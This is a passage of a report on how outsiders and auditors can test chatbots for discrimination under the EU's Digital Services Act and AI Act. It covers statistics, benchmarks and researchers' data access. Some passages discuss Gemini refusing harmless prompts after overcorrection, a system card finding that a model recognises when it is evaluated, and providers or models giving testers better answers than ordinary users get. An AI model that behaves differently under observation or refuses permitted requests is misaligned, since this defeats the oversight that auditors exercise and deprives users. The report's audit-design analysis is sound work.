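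| Representation | The share of each group across many open-ended answers | The sex of the surgeon in 100 stories |
| Equal quality across languages and dialects | Scores on equivalent questions | The same medical question in German, Maltese and Austrian dialect |
| Accessibility | Whether disabled users can complete a task | A blind user finds the source of a claim with a screen reader |

Paired prompts come closest to the legal idea of direct discrimination, because the two users are in a comparable situation by design. They fit disability and age less well. A user who mentions that she is blind may want an answer without a diagram, so giving her the same answer as a sighted user could be worse for her than adapting it.

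To compare error rates between groups, the auditor needs to know which group each question comes from or concerns. Providers often don't record users' ethnicity or religion, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of such data. Refusal rates are easier to compare across languages, as the test of Copilot showed, but the auditor still has to decide whether each refusal was right.

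A test of representation needs a target, and Hacker and colleagues list four: equal numbers for each group, the group's share of the population or profession, a quota that society hopes to reach, and random selection. Suppose women make up 30% of a country's surgeons, and the surgeon is a woman in 30 of 100 generated stories. The model matches the professional share but falls 20 stories short of equal numbers. Measurement cannot settle which target to use. Hacker and colleagues prefer output that reflects a more equal society, though they accept that the right answer may differ between countries.

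Inclusive language raises the same problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a bank did not discriminate against a woman by using the masculine word for "customer" on its forms. In March 2024 Bavaria banned gender-inclusive characters, such as an asterisk inside a noun, in schools and public agencies. A chatbot that used the asterisk by default would seem more inclusive to some users, but it would produce text that Bavarian teachers are not allowed to hand out.

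Some parts of accessibility are easy to test. An auditor can check whether every button has a label that a screen reader can read aloud and whether users can reach it without a mouse. But a chatbot's answer often appears a few words at a time, and a page that passes these checks can still be exhausting to listen to, so the auditor would also need disabled users to try real tasks. The Digital Services Act does not set a pass mark for accessibility. Article 47 only requires the Commission to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

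Satisfying one measure of fairness can mean failing another. Suppose 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults ask a chatbot about dieting, and a refusal with a pointer to medical help is the right response to 200 of the teenagers but only 50 of the adults. A perfect chatbot refuses exactly those requests. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but it refuses 20% of teenagers and 5% of adults. To make the refusal rates equal, the provider would have to refuse 150 more adults unnecessarily or give 150 teenagers an answer they should not get. The provider's claim of equal error rates and a critic's report that the chatbot refuses teenagers four times as often could therefore both be true.

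### Gemini's historical images

A provider can also correct too much, as Google found with Gemini in February 2024. Image models had a record of skewed output. When Washington Post reporters asked Stable Diffusion XL for images of a person receiving social services, it produced only non-white people, although 63% of Americans on food stamps were white. Google tuned Gemini to avoid such results.

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching it. Hacker and colleagues recount that Gemini had depicted Nazi soldiers as racially diverse and American Founding Fathers as dark-skinned, and had produced similar images of the Pope. Raghavan explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended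 and refused some harmless prompts.

The images of Nazi soldiers would have scored well on a simple diversity measure. A better test would use separate lists of open, specific and historical prompts. For open prompts, such as "football players", the auditor would look for a range of people across many images. Images for specific prompts, such as Raghavan's example of "a Black teacher in a classroom", should match the wording, and images for historical prompts should match the historical record. The auditor would also count refusals on all three lists, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by refusing to draw people.

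The same three lists would work for text. They also show why Hacker and colleagues' suggestion to vary the people in outputs at random needs an exception for history. Somebody has to decide where to draw the line between the lists, which is not always obvious. A picture of "a medieval European king" is fairly clearly historical, while "a king in a fairy tale" probably isn't.

### A paired-prompt test with 1,000 pairs

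Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 requests for salary advice and sends each one twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. Reviewers who cannot see the names mark each answer as adequate or inadequate. In 60 pairs, only the group A answer is marked inadequate, and in 30, only the group B answer is. In the other 910 pairs, both answers get the same mark.

The difference is 6% − 3%, or 3 percentage points, to the disadvantage of group A. Chatbots vary their answers even when the name stays the same, so some uneven pairs would occur in any case. But if the names had no effect, each uneven pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 45 of the 90 would go against each group. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, measures how far the result is from an even split:

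z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) = 3.16

A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would arise by chance about 0.16% of the time (*p* = 0.0016, far below the usual threshold of 0.05). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

So if this was the only comparison the auditor planned, the names very probably made a difference. Ethnicity is a less certain explanation, because a name can also suggest age, region or social class. The auditor should use dozens of names for each group and check that the whole gap doesn't come from just one or two of them.

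### 1,200 comparisons

An audit of an EU-wide service could hardly rely on one comparison. Testing ten protected grounds on five tasks in the EU's 24 official languages would take 10 × 5 × 24 = 1,200 comparisons. Even if the chatbot treated every group alike, about 5% of these, or 60, would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and newspapers could report them as discrimination.

The gap in salary advice is stronger than most false alarms, but about two results as strong as this one would still turn up by chance among 1,200. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

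0.05 / 1,200 ≈ 0.00004

The *p*-value of 0.0016 is almost 40 times too large to pass. With 90 uneven pairs, the split would have to be at least 65 to 25 to pass. If the proportions stayed the same, the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs instead of 1,000. Running all 1,200 comparisons at that size would take roughly four million answers.

A difference that is not significant after the correction may still be real, because the correction reduces false alarms but also makes true differences harder to detect. Each added comparison makes the threshold stricter, so a company could hide real differences by adding hundreds of unimportant comparisons. The auditor should therefore settle on a short list before seeing any results, using the risk assessment to pick the tasks and groups where unequal treatment would do the most harm.

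Auditors can also use the first round only to find suspicious cases, then retest those with new prompts. If 60 cases go into the second round, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. With 2,000 new pairs for each case, auditors would detect a true difference like the one in salary advice nearly nine times out of ten, and the chance of any false alarm would stay below 5%.

### Tests of bias in chatbots

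*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's very large paired-prompt test of users' names. The study examined fairness towards the person typing, whereas most earlier research was about people whom an institution judges with the help of AI, such as job applicants. The researchers generated answers to the same request for users with different names, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

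The study covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. According to OpenAI, the 0.1% rate of harmful stereotypes is an average, and some domains on older models reached about 1%. The request "Write a story" produced these stereotypes most often. GPT-4o analysed real conversations, which the researchers did not read, so the tasks were more realistic than those an outsider would invent.

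The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. It also found fewer racial stereotypes, which could mean that ChatGPT produced fewer or that GPT-4o missed more of them. The study used mainly English conversations and common American names, so it provides almost no evidence about, for example, Roma users in Slovakia.

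ChatGPT now runs on much newer models, so the 0.1% figure is mostly of historical interest. But OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. It should therefore have current figures, which the auditor can request.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, tested whether a company's advisory chatbot framed its advice differently depending on the user's implied demographics. The chatbot handled 12,000 queries a day in a regulated field. They sent it 500 queries that differed only in those demographics, and software measured eight features of each answer, such as how often it hedged, how strongly it recommended something, and whether it stressed risks or opportunities. Three features differed by demographic group after a correction for multiple comparisons, with the clearest differences in the framing of risk and the strength of recommendations. In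 a second system, which wrote marketing copy, two features differed.

These results show that bias can exist in tone even when no answer is false or insulting. Paul and Nandy report *p*-values without effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the differences were. Some differences may be justified. The demographic attributes in their method include age and income, and a good adviser would probably stress risk more to a pensioner with small savings than to a rich 30-year-old. The test detects that the answer depends on the user, but a person has to decide whether that is appropriate.

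Their rule for passing has a more serious flaw. A system passes if none of the eight features shows a statistically significant difference, so a company can improve its chances by testing less. With 50 queries instead of 500, the same chatbot might well have passed.

### From the law to benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to turn the whole AI Act into benchmarks. They sorted its requirements under six ethical principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", translated these into technical requirements and chose existing tests for the ones they could measure.

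Bias and fairness can be tested separately. Bias tests measure how a model portrays groups. The BBQ benchmark, for example, includes questions that the given text does not contain enough information to answer, and checks whether the model falls back on a prejudice. Fairness tests measure how a model treats people in a specific task. One checks whether the model's guess about a person's income depends on the person's sex. Another compares the model's recommendations for people with different protected characteristics.

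Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, all scored between 0.58 and 0.68 on non-discrimination and fairness. They all scored at least 0.96 on social and environmental well-being, which includes tests for toxic language. The models had apparently learned to avoid toxic language much better than unequal treatment, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

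A score of 0.68 has no legal meaning. The AI Act sets no pass mark, and Guldimann and colleagues state that their suite is not official auditing software. The score is a simple average, so a model with 1.00 for bias and 0.36 for fairness would get the same score as one with 0.68 for both. The suite's categories are also debatable. It tests whether a change of dialect affects a model's answers and counts the result towards technical robustness, though a speaker of that dialect might reasonably call it a matter of fairness.

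The project is still useful because it shows each step from the legal text to a number. A critic can accept the income test but reject the averaging, which would be impossible if a company published only the final score.

Benchmarks like these probably do not predict how a chatbot treats its users. Guldimann and colleagues tested models without the memory, search and filters that a product adds. A benchmark can even rank two products in the wrong order, as Wang and colleagues found with a test of social bias. The tasks also differ from what users ask for. Eloundou and colleagues developed their method because people ask chatbots to write CVs and recommend films, whereas fairness research had concentrated on decisions such as screening CVs. A bad score justifies a closer look, but an auditor should not accept a good score in place of tests on the product.

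### Bias in what a model communicates

Most of these benchmarks compare protected groups. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a broader problem, in which a model's output systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives. They distinguish this from data bias, which lies in the training material and is only one possible cause. A company can also introduce a slant on purpose, or by accident when it trains a model to avoid harmful content. Reviewing earlier research, they report that most models lean liberal and centre on the United States, but that some lean conservative on particular issues.

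A chatbot can show such a slant without saying anything false. Asked about rent control, it might give four arguments for and one against, all accurate. Auditors could count the arguments or send paired prompts that differ only in the name of a party, but they would again need a target. The target could be equal space for every party, space in proportion to votes, or space in proportion to the strength of the evidence, though the parties disagree about how strong the evidence is.

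Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act address communication bias mostly as a by-product of rules aimed at safety and illegal content. They want competition policy and rules on the design of the technology to supplement both laws, partly because a slant does more damage if a few companies supply most people's information. They seem right about the content rules, but a steady slant towards one party would fall under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act even if every answer was lawful. OpenAI could measure a change in slant between two versions of a model without first agreeing on what perfect neutrality would be.

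### How much disparity is too much

A provider can object that all these tests produce a number and that no EU text defines which number is acceptable. Neither the Charter nor the Digital Services Act sets a tolerable gap between groups, so an auditor who finds a difference of 3 points would have to invent the standard for judging it a breach.

Discrimination lawyers could reply that their field has never depended on a single numerical threshold. Direct discrimination is prohibited apart from narrow exceptions, so an employer cannot defend himself by showing that he treated 97% of women properly. For indirect discrimination, a court considers the disadvantage and then whether it is justified. An auditor could similarly report the gap, ask OpenAI for its reasons and check whether a known technique would have reduced it. This works well for large gaps, but when the gap is small and the answers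 vary randomly, two competent auditors could still disagree.

Paul and Nandy have a more practical reply. They accept that the law supplies no number and require the provider to declare one in advance, with its reasons and sources, so that others can contest it. They worked out the details for robustness, meaning resistance to errors and attacks. The required pass rate is the higher of two figures: a floor taken from outside, such as a published benchmark, and the rate the provider claimed earlier minus a declared tolerance. For fairness, they set only a significance level, but one can adapt the idea:

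largest acceptable gap = the smaller of (an outside ceiling) and (the earlier gap + a declared tolerance)

If the previous model had a gap of 1 point, the declared tolerance was 1 point and the ceiling was 3, the limit would be 2 points. The interval for salary advice, 1.1 to 4.9, includes that limit, so the result would be inconclusive and the auditor would need more pairs.

This fits the Delegated Regulation, under which the provider supplies benchmarks and the auditor may criticise them. Its weakness is that no authority has published a ceiling for chatbots. Until one does, a provider can set a generous ceiling and stay within it. But the provider would have to declare that ceiling in writing, and the Commission could compare it with those of competitors.

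Some claims can be tested without a legal threshold. If a company announces that its chatbot makes "no difference" between groups, a reliable difference of even 1 point shows that the announcement is false, whether or not the difference is unlawful. But the company cannot prove its claim with a test that merely fails to find a difference. It has to state a margin and show that the difference lies within it. For a margin of half a point, a single comparison would take about 14,000 pairs if uneven pairs were as common as in the salary test.

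## Why verification from outside is hard

Even a test with 14,000 pairs shows only how a chatbot answered the people who ran it. Testers' chances of finding out whether other users get the same treatment depend heavily on legal rights of access.

### Three views of one chatbot

The auditor OpenAI pays has a right to internal data. A vetted researcher receives only the internal data covered by a request a regulator approved. Anyone else with an account sees what a customer sees.

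| | Paid auditor | Vetted researcher | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to their own prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other people's conversations | On demand | Only if the approved request covers them | No |
| Hidden instructions and filter settings | On demand | Only if the approved request covers them | No |
| Experiments in the company's testing environment | Yes | No clear right | No |
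| Publication | The provider publishes the report and may cut confidential parts | The researcher must publish the results free of charge | Free to publish |

Suppose ChatGPT gives Portuguese voters in Belgium the wrong deadline. An account holder can prove that it gave this answer on a particular day. A vetted researcher with suitable logs could estimate how many people received it, and the auditor could trace it to an edit in the hidden instructions. The auditor can see the most, but Albert found that auditors in the first round mostly stuck to procedural checks on systemic risk, so there is good reason for others to look too.

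### From an application to the data

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(4) covers internal data and requires a regulator's approval. Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible" on the service, and researchers can use this route without vetted researcher status.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect at the end of October 2025, sets out the procedure for accessing internal data.

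1. A researcher applies through an online portal for one project and one provider. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data, and describe how they will protect it.
2. The application goes to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the provider is established, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can also apply to the coordinator in their own country. That coordinator forwards the application with an initial assessment, but the provider's coordinator makes the decision, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*
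3. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the provider a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. The reasoned request sets the date and conditions of access. The provider may have to transmit the data, or let the researcher analyse it in a secure environment that it never leaves.
5. The provider has 15 days to ask for an amendment, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
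6. A provider that disagrees with the decision has five working days to ask for mediation. The coordinator may refuse to take part. If it agrees, the parties have 20 working days to start and at most 40 more to finish. The provider pays, and can go to court at any point.

If every step took the maximum time, the process would last about 33 weeks. Someone who applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 would get the final answer in late August, or later if the coordinator extended its deadline or OpenAI went to court.

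Article 40(5) lets a provider ask to amend a data access request only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. OpenAI might use the first ground if asked for error rates by ethnicity, since it may not know its users' ethnicity. It might use the second to protect its hidden instructions.

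The coordinator must then consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access conditions would prevent it. According to the regulation's recitals, commercial considerations should affect how access is given rather than automatically block it. A researcher might therefore be allowed to read the hidden instructions in a secure environment but not to take a copy.

The recitals also give examples of data that researchers can request, including histories of the content individual users were shown, data used for personalisation, records of changes to moderation systems, and results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users. For a chatbot, this could mean the change history of a safety filter or a comparison of how often two models encouraged teenagers to diet. The examples do not include the model itself. Article 40(4) gives access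 to "data", which probably does not include the right to send new prompts to an unreleased model.

Providers must publish catalogues of their data to help researchers decide what to ask for. In a keynote reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may ask for data that is missing from a catalogue, but they first have to guess that it exists. Weller thinks guessing is harder for search engines than for social networks, because outsiders know less about how search engines organise their data.

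### AlgorithmWatch's request and other early attempts

AlgorithmWatch tried to use Article 40(4) on 17 February 2024, the day it was supposed to take effect, to get data on the use of chatbots before the European Parliament election. The detailed rules did not exist yet, and they only began to apply 20 months later, well after the election.

In late October 2025, during the first week of the new data access procedure, AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator for data on Google's AI Overviews. It asked how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google and read the summary, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* Google has the search logs that could provide these figures. AlgorithmWatch argued that if readers stop visiting news sites, reliable reporting may no longer pay for itself, which would harm media pluralism.

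Researchers had obtained no data through vetted-researcher access by mid-September 2026. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for social media data and some about AI features, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. Four months later, Weller said that the coordinators still hadn't approved any applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its "vetted-researcher access", but they seem to have mistaken an application for an approval.

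A refusal from the first wave of applications shows how demanding the procedure is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, and the Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed five of seven criteria, including data security, the justification for the data and time frames, and independence from commercial interests.

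The application even failed to prove that the applicants were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because they had submitted the proof in a language that was not one of the Irish authority's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and say they applied before the coordinators had published guidance. They recommend treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. That is good advice for a large university, but a small group that wants to test a chatbot in Maltese may have no such staff.

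While AlgorithmWatch waited, other researchers studied AI Overviews without Google's internal data. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler, which visits pages automatically, to examine when the summaries appear, whether their claims match the sources, and how they affect publishers. Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) reports that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found the summaries cut clicks to publishers by 40% without measurably improving users' view of search quality. This answers a good part of AlgorithmWatch's question. Google's logs would still be valuable because they could break the effect down by country, language and type of publisher.

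### What is public when conversations are private

Article 40(12) covers only data that is "publicly accessible" in the service's online interface. On a social network, this includes posts that anyone can open. ChatGPT has very little such data beyond its directory of custom GPTs and, from January 2027, the advertising repository. Other people's conversations are private, so the provision gives no access to them.

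It is less clear whether an answer to the researcher's own prompt counts as publicly accessible under Article 40(12). The better reading is that it does if any member of the public could get an answer by typing the same prompt. OpenAI could object that the answer did not exist before the researcher asked for it and that only the researcher can see it. But a page of search results also appears only after someone enters a query, and Article 40(12) applies to search engines by name. If results generated in response to a query did not count, the provision would give researchers almost nothing to study on a search engine.

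Some chatbot answers may not count as "publicly accessible" under the Act. An answer shaped by a user's stored memories is not available to everyone, and an answer from a model that only paying customers can use is a doubtful case. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that the Act never defines the term and that Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its research interface. They would include everything a platform actively recommends to users, along with the accompanying technical information. For a chatbot, that could include a label showing that a filter had rewritten the answer.

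### The data-access decision against X

The Commission's December 2025 decision against X is the best guide to Article 40(12) so far. The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for breaching the rules on researchers' access to public data. Members of the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, so outsiders can read the Commission's reasoning in some detail.

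X had replaced free access for researchers with a paid interface. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that for the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. Three employees later handled applications part-time, and in May 2024 the acceptance rate was 4.7%. X rejected applicants because they worked outside the EU or because it considered their research too loosely connected to systemic risks.

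X argued that even public posts can reveal sensitive information in bulk, and that hostile governments or businesses might pose as researchers. But X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. The Commission found that Article 40(12) does not require researchers to be based in the EU or affiliated with an institution, and that the fees had unlawfully restricted access. It also interpreted the purpose of the research broadly, so a study of elections worldwide can qualify if it helps people understand risks in the EU.

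The passages of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that matter most for chatbots concern scraping, the automated collection of data from a website. X's terms prohibited scraping without prior written consent. The Commission concludes that such a ban contradicts Article 40(12) when it applies to eligible researchers, and that making them ask for permission first causes undue delay. It explains that researchers need automated access to study recommendation and advertising systems by "probing those systems and observing how they react to specific stimuli", which is also how an output test examines a chatbot.

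OpenAI can point out that the case concerned a social network and posts that already existed. Sending a prompt also uses far more of the company's computing power than copying a post. These differences are fair grounds for limiting the number of prompts, but they hardly justify banning all automated testing by eligible researchers.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches, although the European Board for Digital Services had called it "overall inadequate". X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside firm will audit the result.

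Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that easier applications for data access will be enough. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, recorded everything the platforms sent them, and then looked for the same posts in the official research interfaces. On Instagram, the interface's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of technical information that its website transmits. Much of the missing information concerned moderation, such as labels and signs that the platform had shown a post to fewer people.

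A research interface for ChatGPT could have similar gaps if OpenAI left out the filters, the memory or the advertisements. Testers could look for these gaps by comparing the research interface with the app, as Wang and colleagues did with the developer interface.

### Practical obstacles

Personalisation makes it hard to know which users a test's results apply to. Stanusch and colleagues recommend using a clean browser and a new conversation for each prompt and, where possible, not logging in. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the results reflect what a user with no history would see, and many real users have used the product for years. Test accounts with invented histories, like those used to check the option without profiling, can partly address this.

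Invented conversation histories may still be too tidy. Volunteers can donate their real conversations instead, which Weller recommends as a supplement to other sources. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and they will probably leave out their most embarrassing questions. An auditor could avoid both problems by drawing a random sample of accounts from the company's own records.

Companies also change a model or filter without telling anyone. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got AI Overviews about German politics, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Such summaries were less common in tests shortly before the organisation's application in October, and it could not tell whether Google had reacted to a complaint or changed the feature for another reason. Copilot's election block also weakened without explanation between two tests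 in 2024.

The simplest remedy is to send a fixed set of prompts every day. With 100 independent answers a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would usually become visible after four or five days. A collapse in refusals from 90% to 30% would be obvious on the first day. Such monitoring shows when a change happened, but to find its cause, researchers need the company's change history, which they can request under Article 40(4).

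Companies can also sue researchers for breaching their terms of service, or block their access within seconds. The decision against X makes it harder for providers to use their terms against eligible researchers, but lets them carry out technical checks to find ineligible scrapers. Marsh and Seiling suggest that blocked researchers should show the platform that they qualify and ask it to exempt their IP address. This could work well for social media posts, which stay the same whoever collects them. With a chatbot, however, the exemption also shows the company which prompts come from a tester. A regulator could certify researchers' accounts and disclose their identity to the provider only in a dispute, but Article 40 does not provide for this.

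Money and time limit what outsiders can test even if nobody blocks them. Stanusch and colleagues write that research interfaces to chatbots are rare and that software to prompt a consumer product automatically is expensive to build and run. At Wang and colleagues' pace, collecting the answers for the fairness audit with 1,200 comparisons would take about nine years. Free quotas for researchers would help, as would publishing collected answers so that several teams could use them.

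Privacy law protects the conversation logs that would make the best evidence. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often name others who never agreed to share their information. Under the data-access regulation, a request for personal data must have a legal basis in the General Data Protection Regulation, such as a task in the public interest, and researchers must show that they have assessed the risks. Once the coordinator has made the request, the provider is legally obliged to share the data and cannot refuse simply by citing privacy law.

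Deleting names doesn't make the logs anonymous, because a few details about a job and an illness can identify someone in a small town. Stronger anonymisation can remove the cases auditors are looking for. A similar problem arose under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, which requires Google to share its search logs with competitors, including some AI chatbots. Google's anonymisation discarded almost every rare search and left little of use to competitors, PPC Land reports. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share more detailed data, protected by contracts and audits.

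A secure environment is the best remedy for the same problem in chatbot logs. The researcher analyses the full conversations inside it and takes away only totals. These must not be too small, because a total such as "two Maltese-speaking users with HIV" could identify the people counted. If a language model labels the conversations, it should also run inside the environment. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that sending personal data to an outside company's model for evaluation requires a formal data processing agreement.

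Most logs don't record users' religion or ethnic origin, which a fairness test may need to compare groups. Guessing these traits would create new sensitive data, and wrong guesses could distort the comparison. Researchers can avoid guessing by using invented users and paired prompts that differ only in the user's stated group. To study real users, they could ask volunteers to state their group and consent to an analysis of their conversations, though members of a persecuted minority may have good reasons to decline.

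Finally, the model may recognise a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety, found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. This is not surprising, because test prompts are often cleaner and more artificial than real messages. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully in it than with ordinary users. This makes good test results less reassuring, although the finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra gives voters worse answers outside tests.

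To make a test harder for the model to detect, testers can use real prompts, including their spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and place the critical question in the middle of a longer conversation. They can also compare the test results with logs of real conversations. If the chatbot makes more mistakes on similar questions in the logs, the test is misleading, whether or not the model detected it.

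### Why answers alone cannot prove fairness

A company that claims its chatbot treats all groups equally is making a claim about everyone who uses it. A tester sees only the answers to the chosen prompts. The gap between two groups across all users is

overall gap = *s* × gap in tested situations + (1 − *s*) × gap in all other situations

where *s* is the share of real use that the test represents. Suppose a test represents 60% of real use and finds no gap. If there is a gap of 5 points in the other 40%, the overall gap is 2 points. The tester has no data on that 40% and may not even know that *s* is 60%.

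A company could recognise outside testers by their internet addresses, new accounts or regular timing and give them better answers than other users get. Sending more prompts would not correct for this. Similarly, it became known in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Testers can also be treated differently without any deceit, for instance if a chatbot handles new accounts more cautiously.

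In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues consider a company that can replace its model after an audit, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions measures a gap in how it treats different groups better than random sampling, because the new model can repeat every answer the auditor has seen and still answer other questions differently. Large language models are extremely flexible, so choosing prompts cleverly does not protect an auditor against a dishonest provider.

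Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internal workings and obtain information about how the company built it. This access would make it harder for a company to hide a special mode for testers. To settle a fairness claim, auditors would still need a good sample of answers, because nobody can yet tell from a model's billions of numbers how it will advise Fatima and Julia on their salaries.

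The argument is convincing against claims that a chatbot is fair but much weaker against evidence that it is unfair, because outsiders can refute a claim even if they could never prove it. For example, AlgorithmWatch needed only a few searches to contradict Google's statement that AI Overviews would not appear for political topics.

The possibility of special treatment strengthens findings of discrimination. A company that recognised testers would presumably give them better answers, so if testers still find discrimination, ordinary users are unlikely to be better off. The provider can still object that the prompts were unusual or that it has since replaced the model. Testers should therefore record the date, the settings and the complete answers, and repeat the test before publishing.

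### Better access for auditors and researchers

One proposal is for providers to keep fixed versions of a chatbot so that others can repeat a test months later. The fixed version would need the same hidden instructions, filters and search results as the original, because a model given today's web pages may answer a question about last year's election differently. It would also have to match what the public used. To let auditors check this, the provider could store a digital fingerprint of the model and settings with each live answer, and the auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of the test version.

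A second proposal addresses the choice of prompts by having the provider's software save a random sample of real conversations as they take place, along with the model version and the filters' decisions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would save 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. The auditor should control the random selection, since a company that chose the conversations could leave out the bad ones. Auditing for rare harms would require larger samples of the relevant conversations. The sample would have to stay in a secure environment, and users should know that it exists.

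An auditor working on site in such an environment could combine this sample with experiments, such as replaying real questions with a filter switched on and off, without removing any personal data from the building. Vetted researchers could analyse the sample, but they would probably need the provider's consent to run the experiments.

Unannounced testing addresses the fear of special treatment most directly. The auditor, or a contractor, would open ordinary accounts at different times and places and use them like normal customers. Outside researchers can do this too, but the auditor can also look up its prompts in the company's logs some weeks later and check whether they went through the same model, instructions and filters as similar questions from the public.
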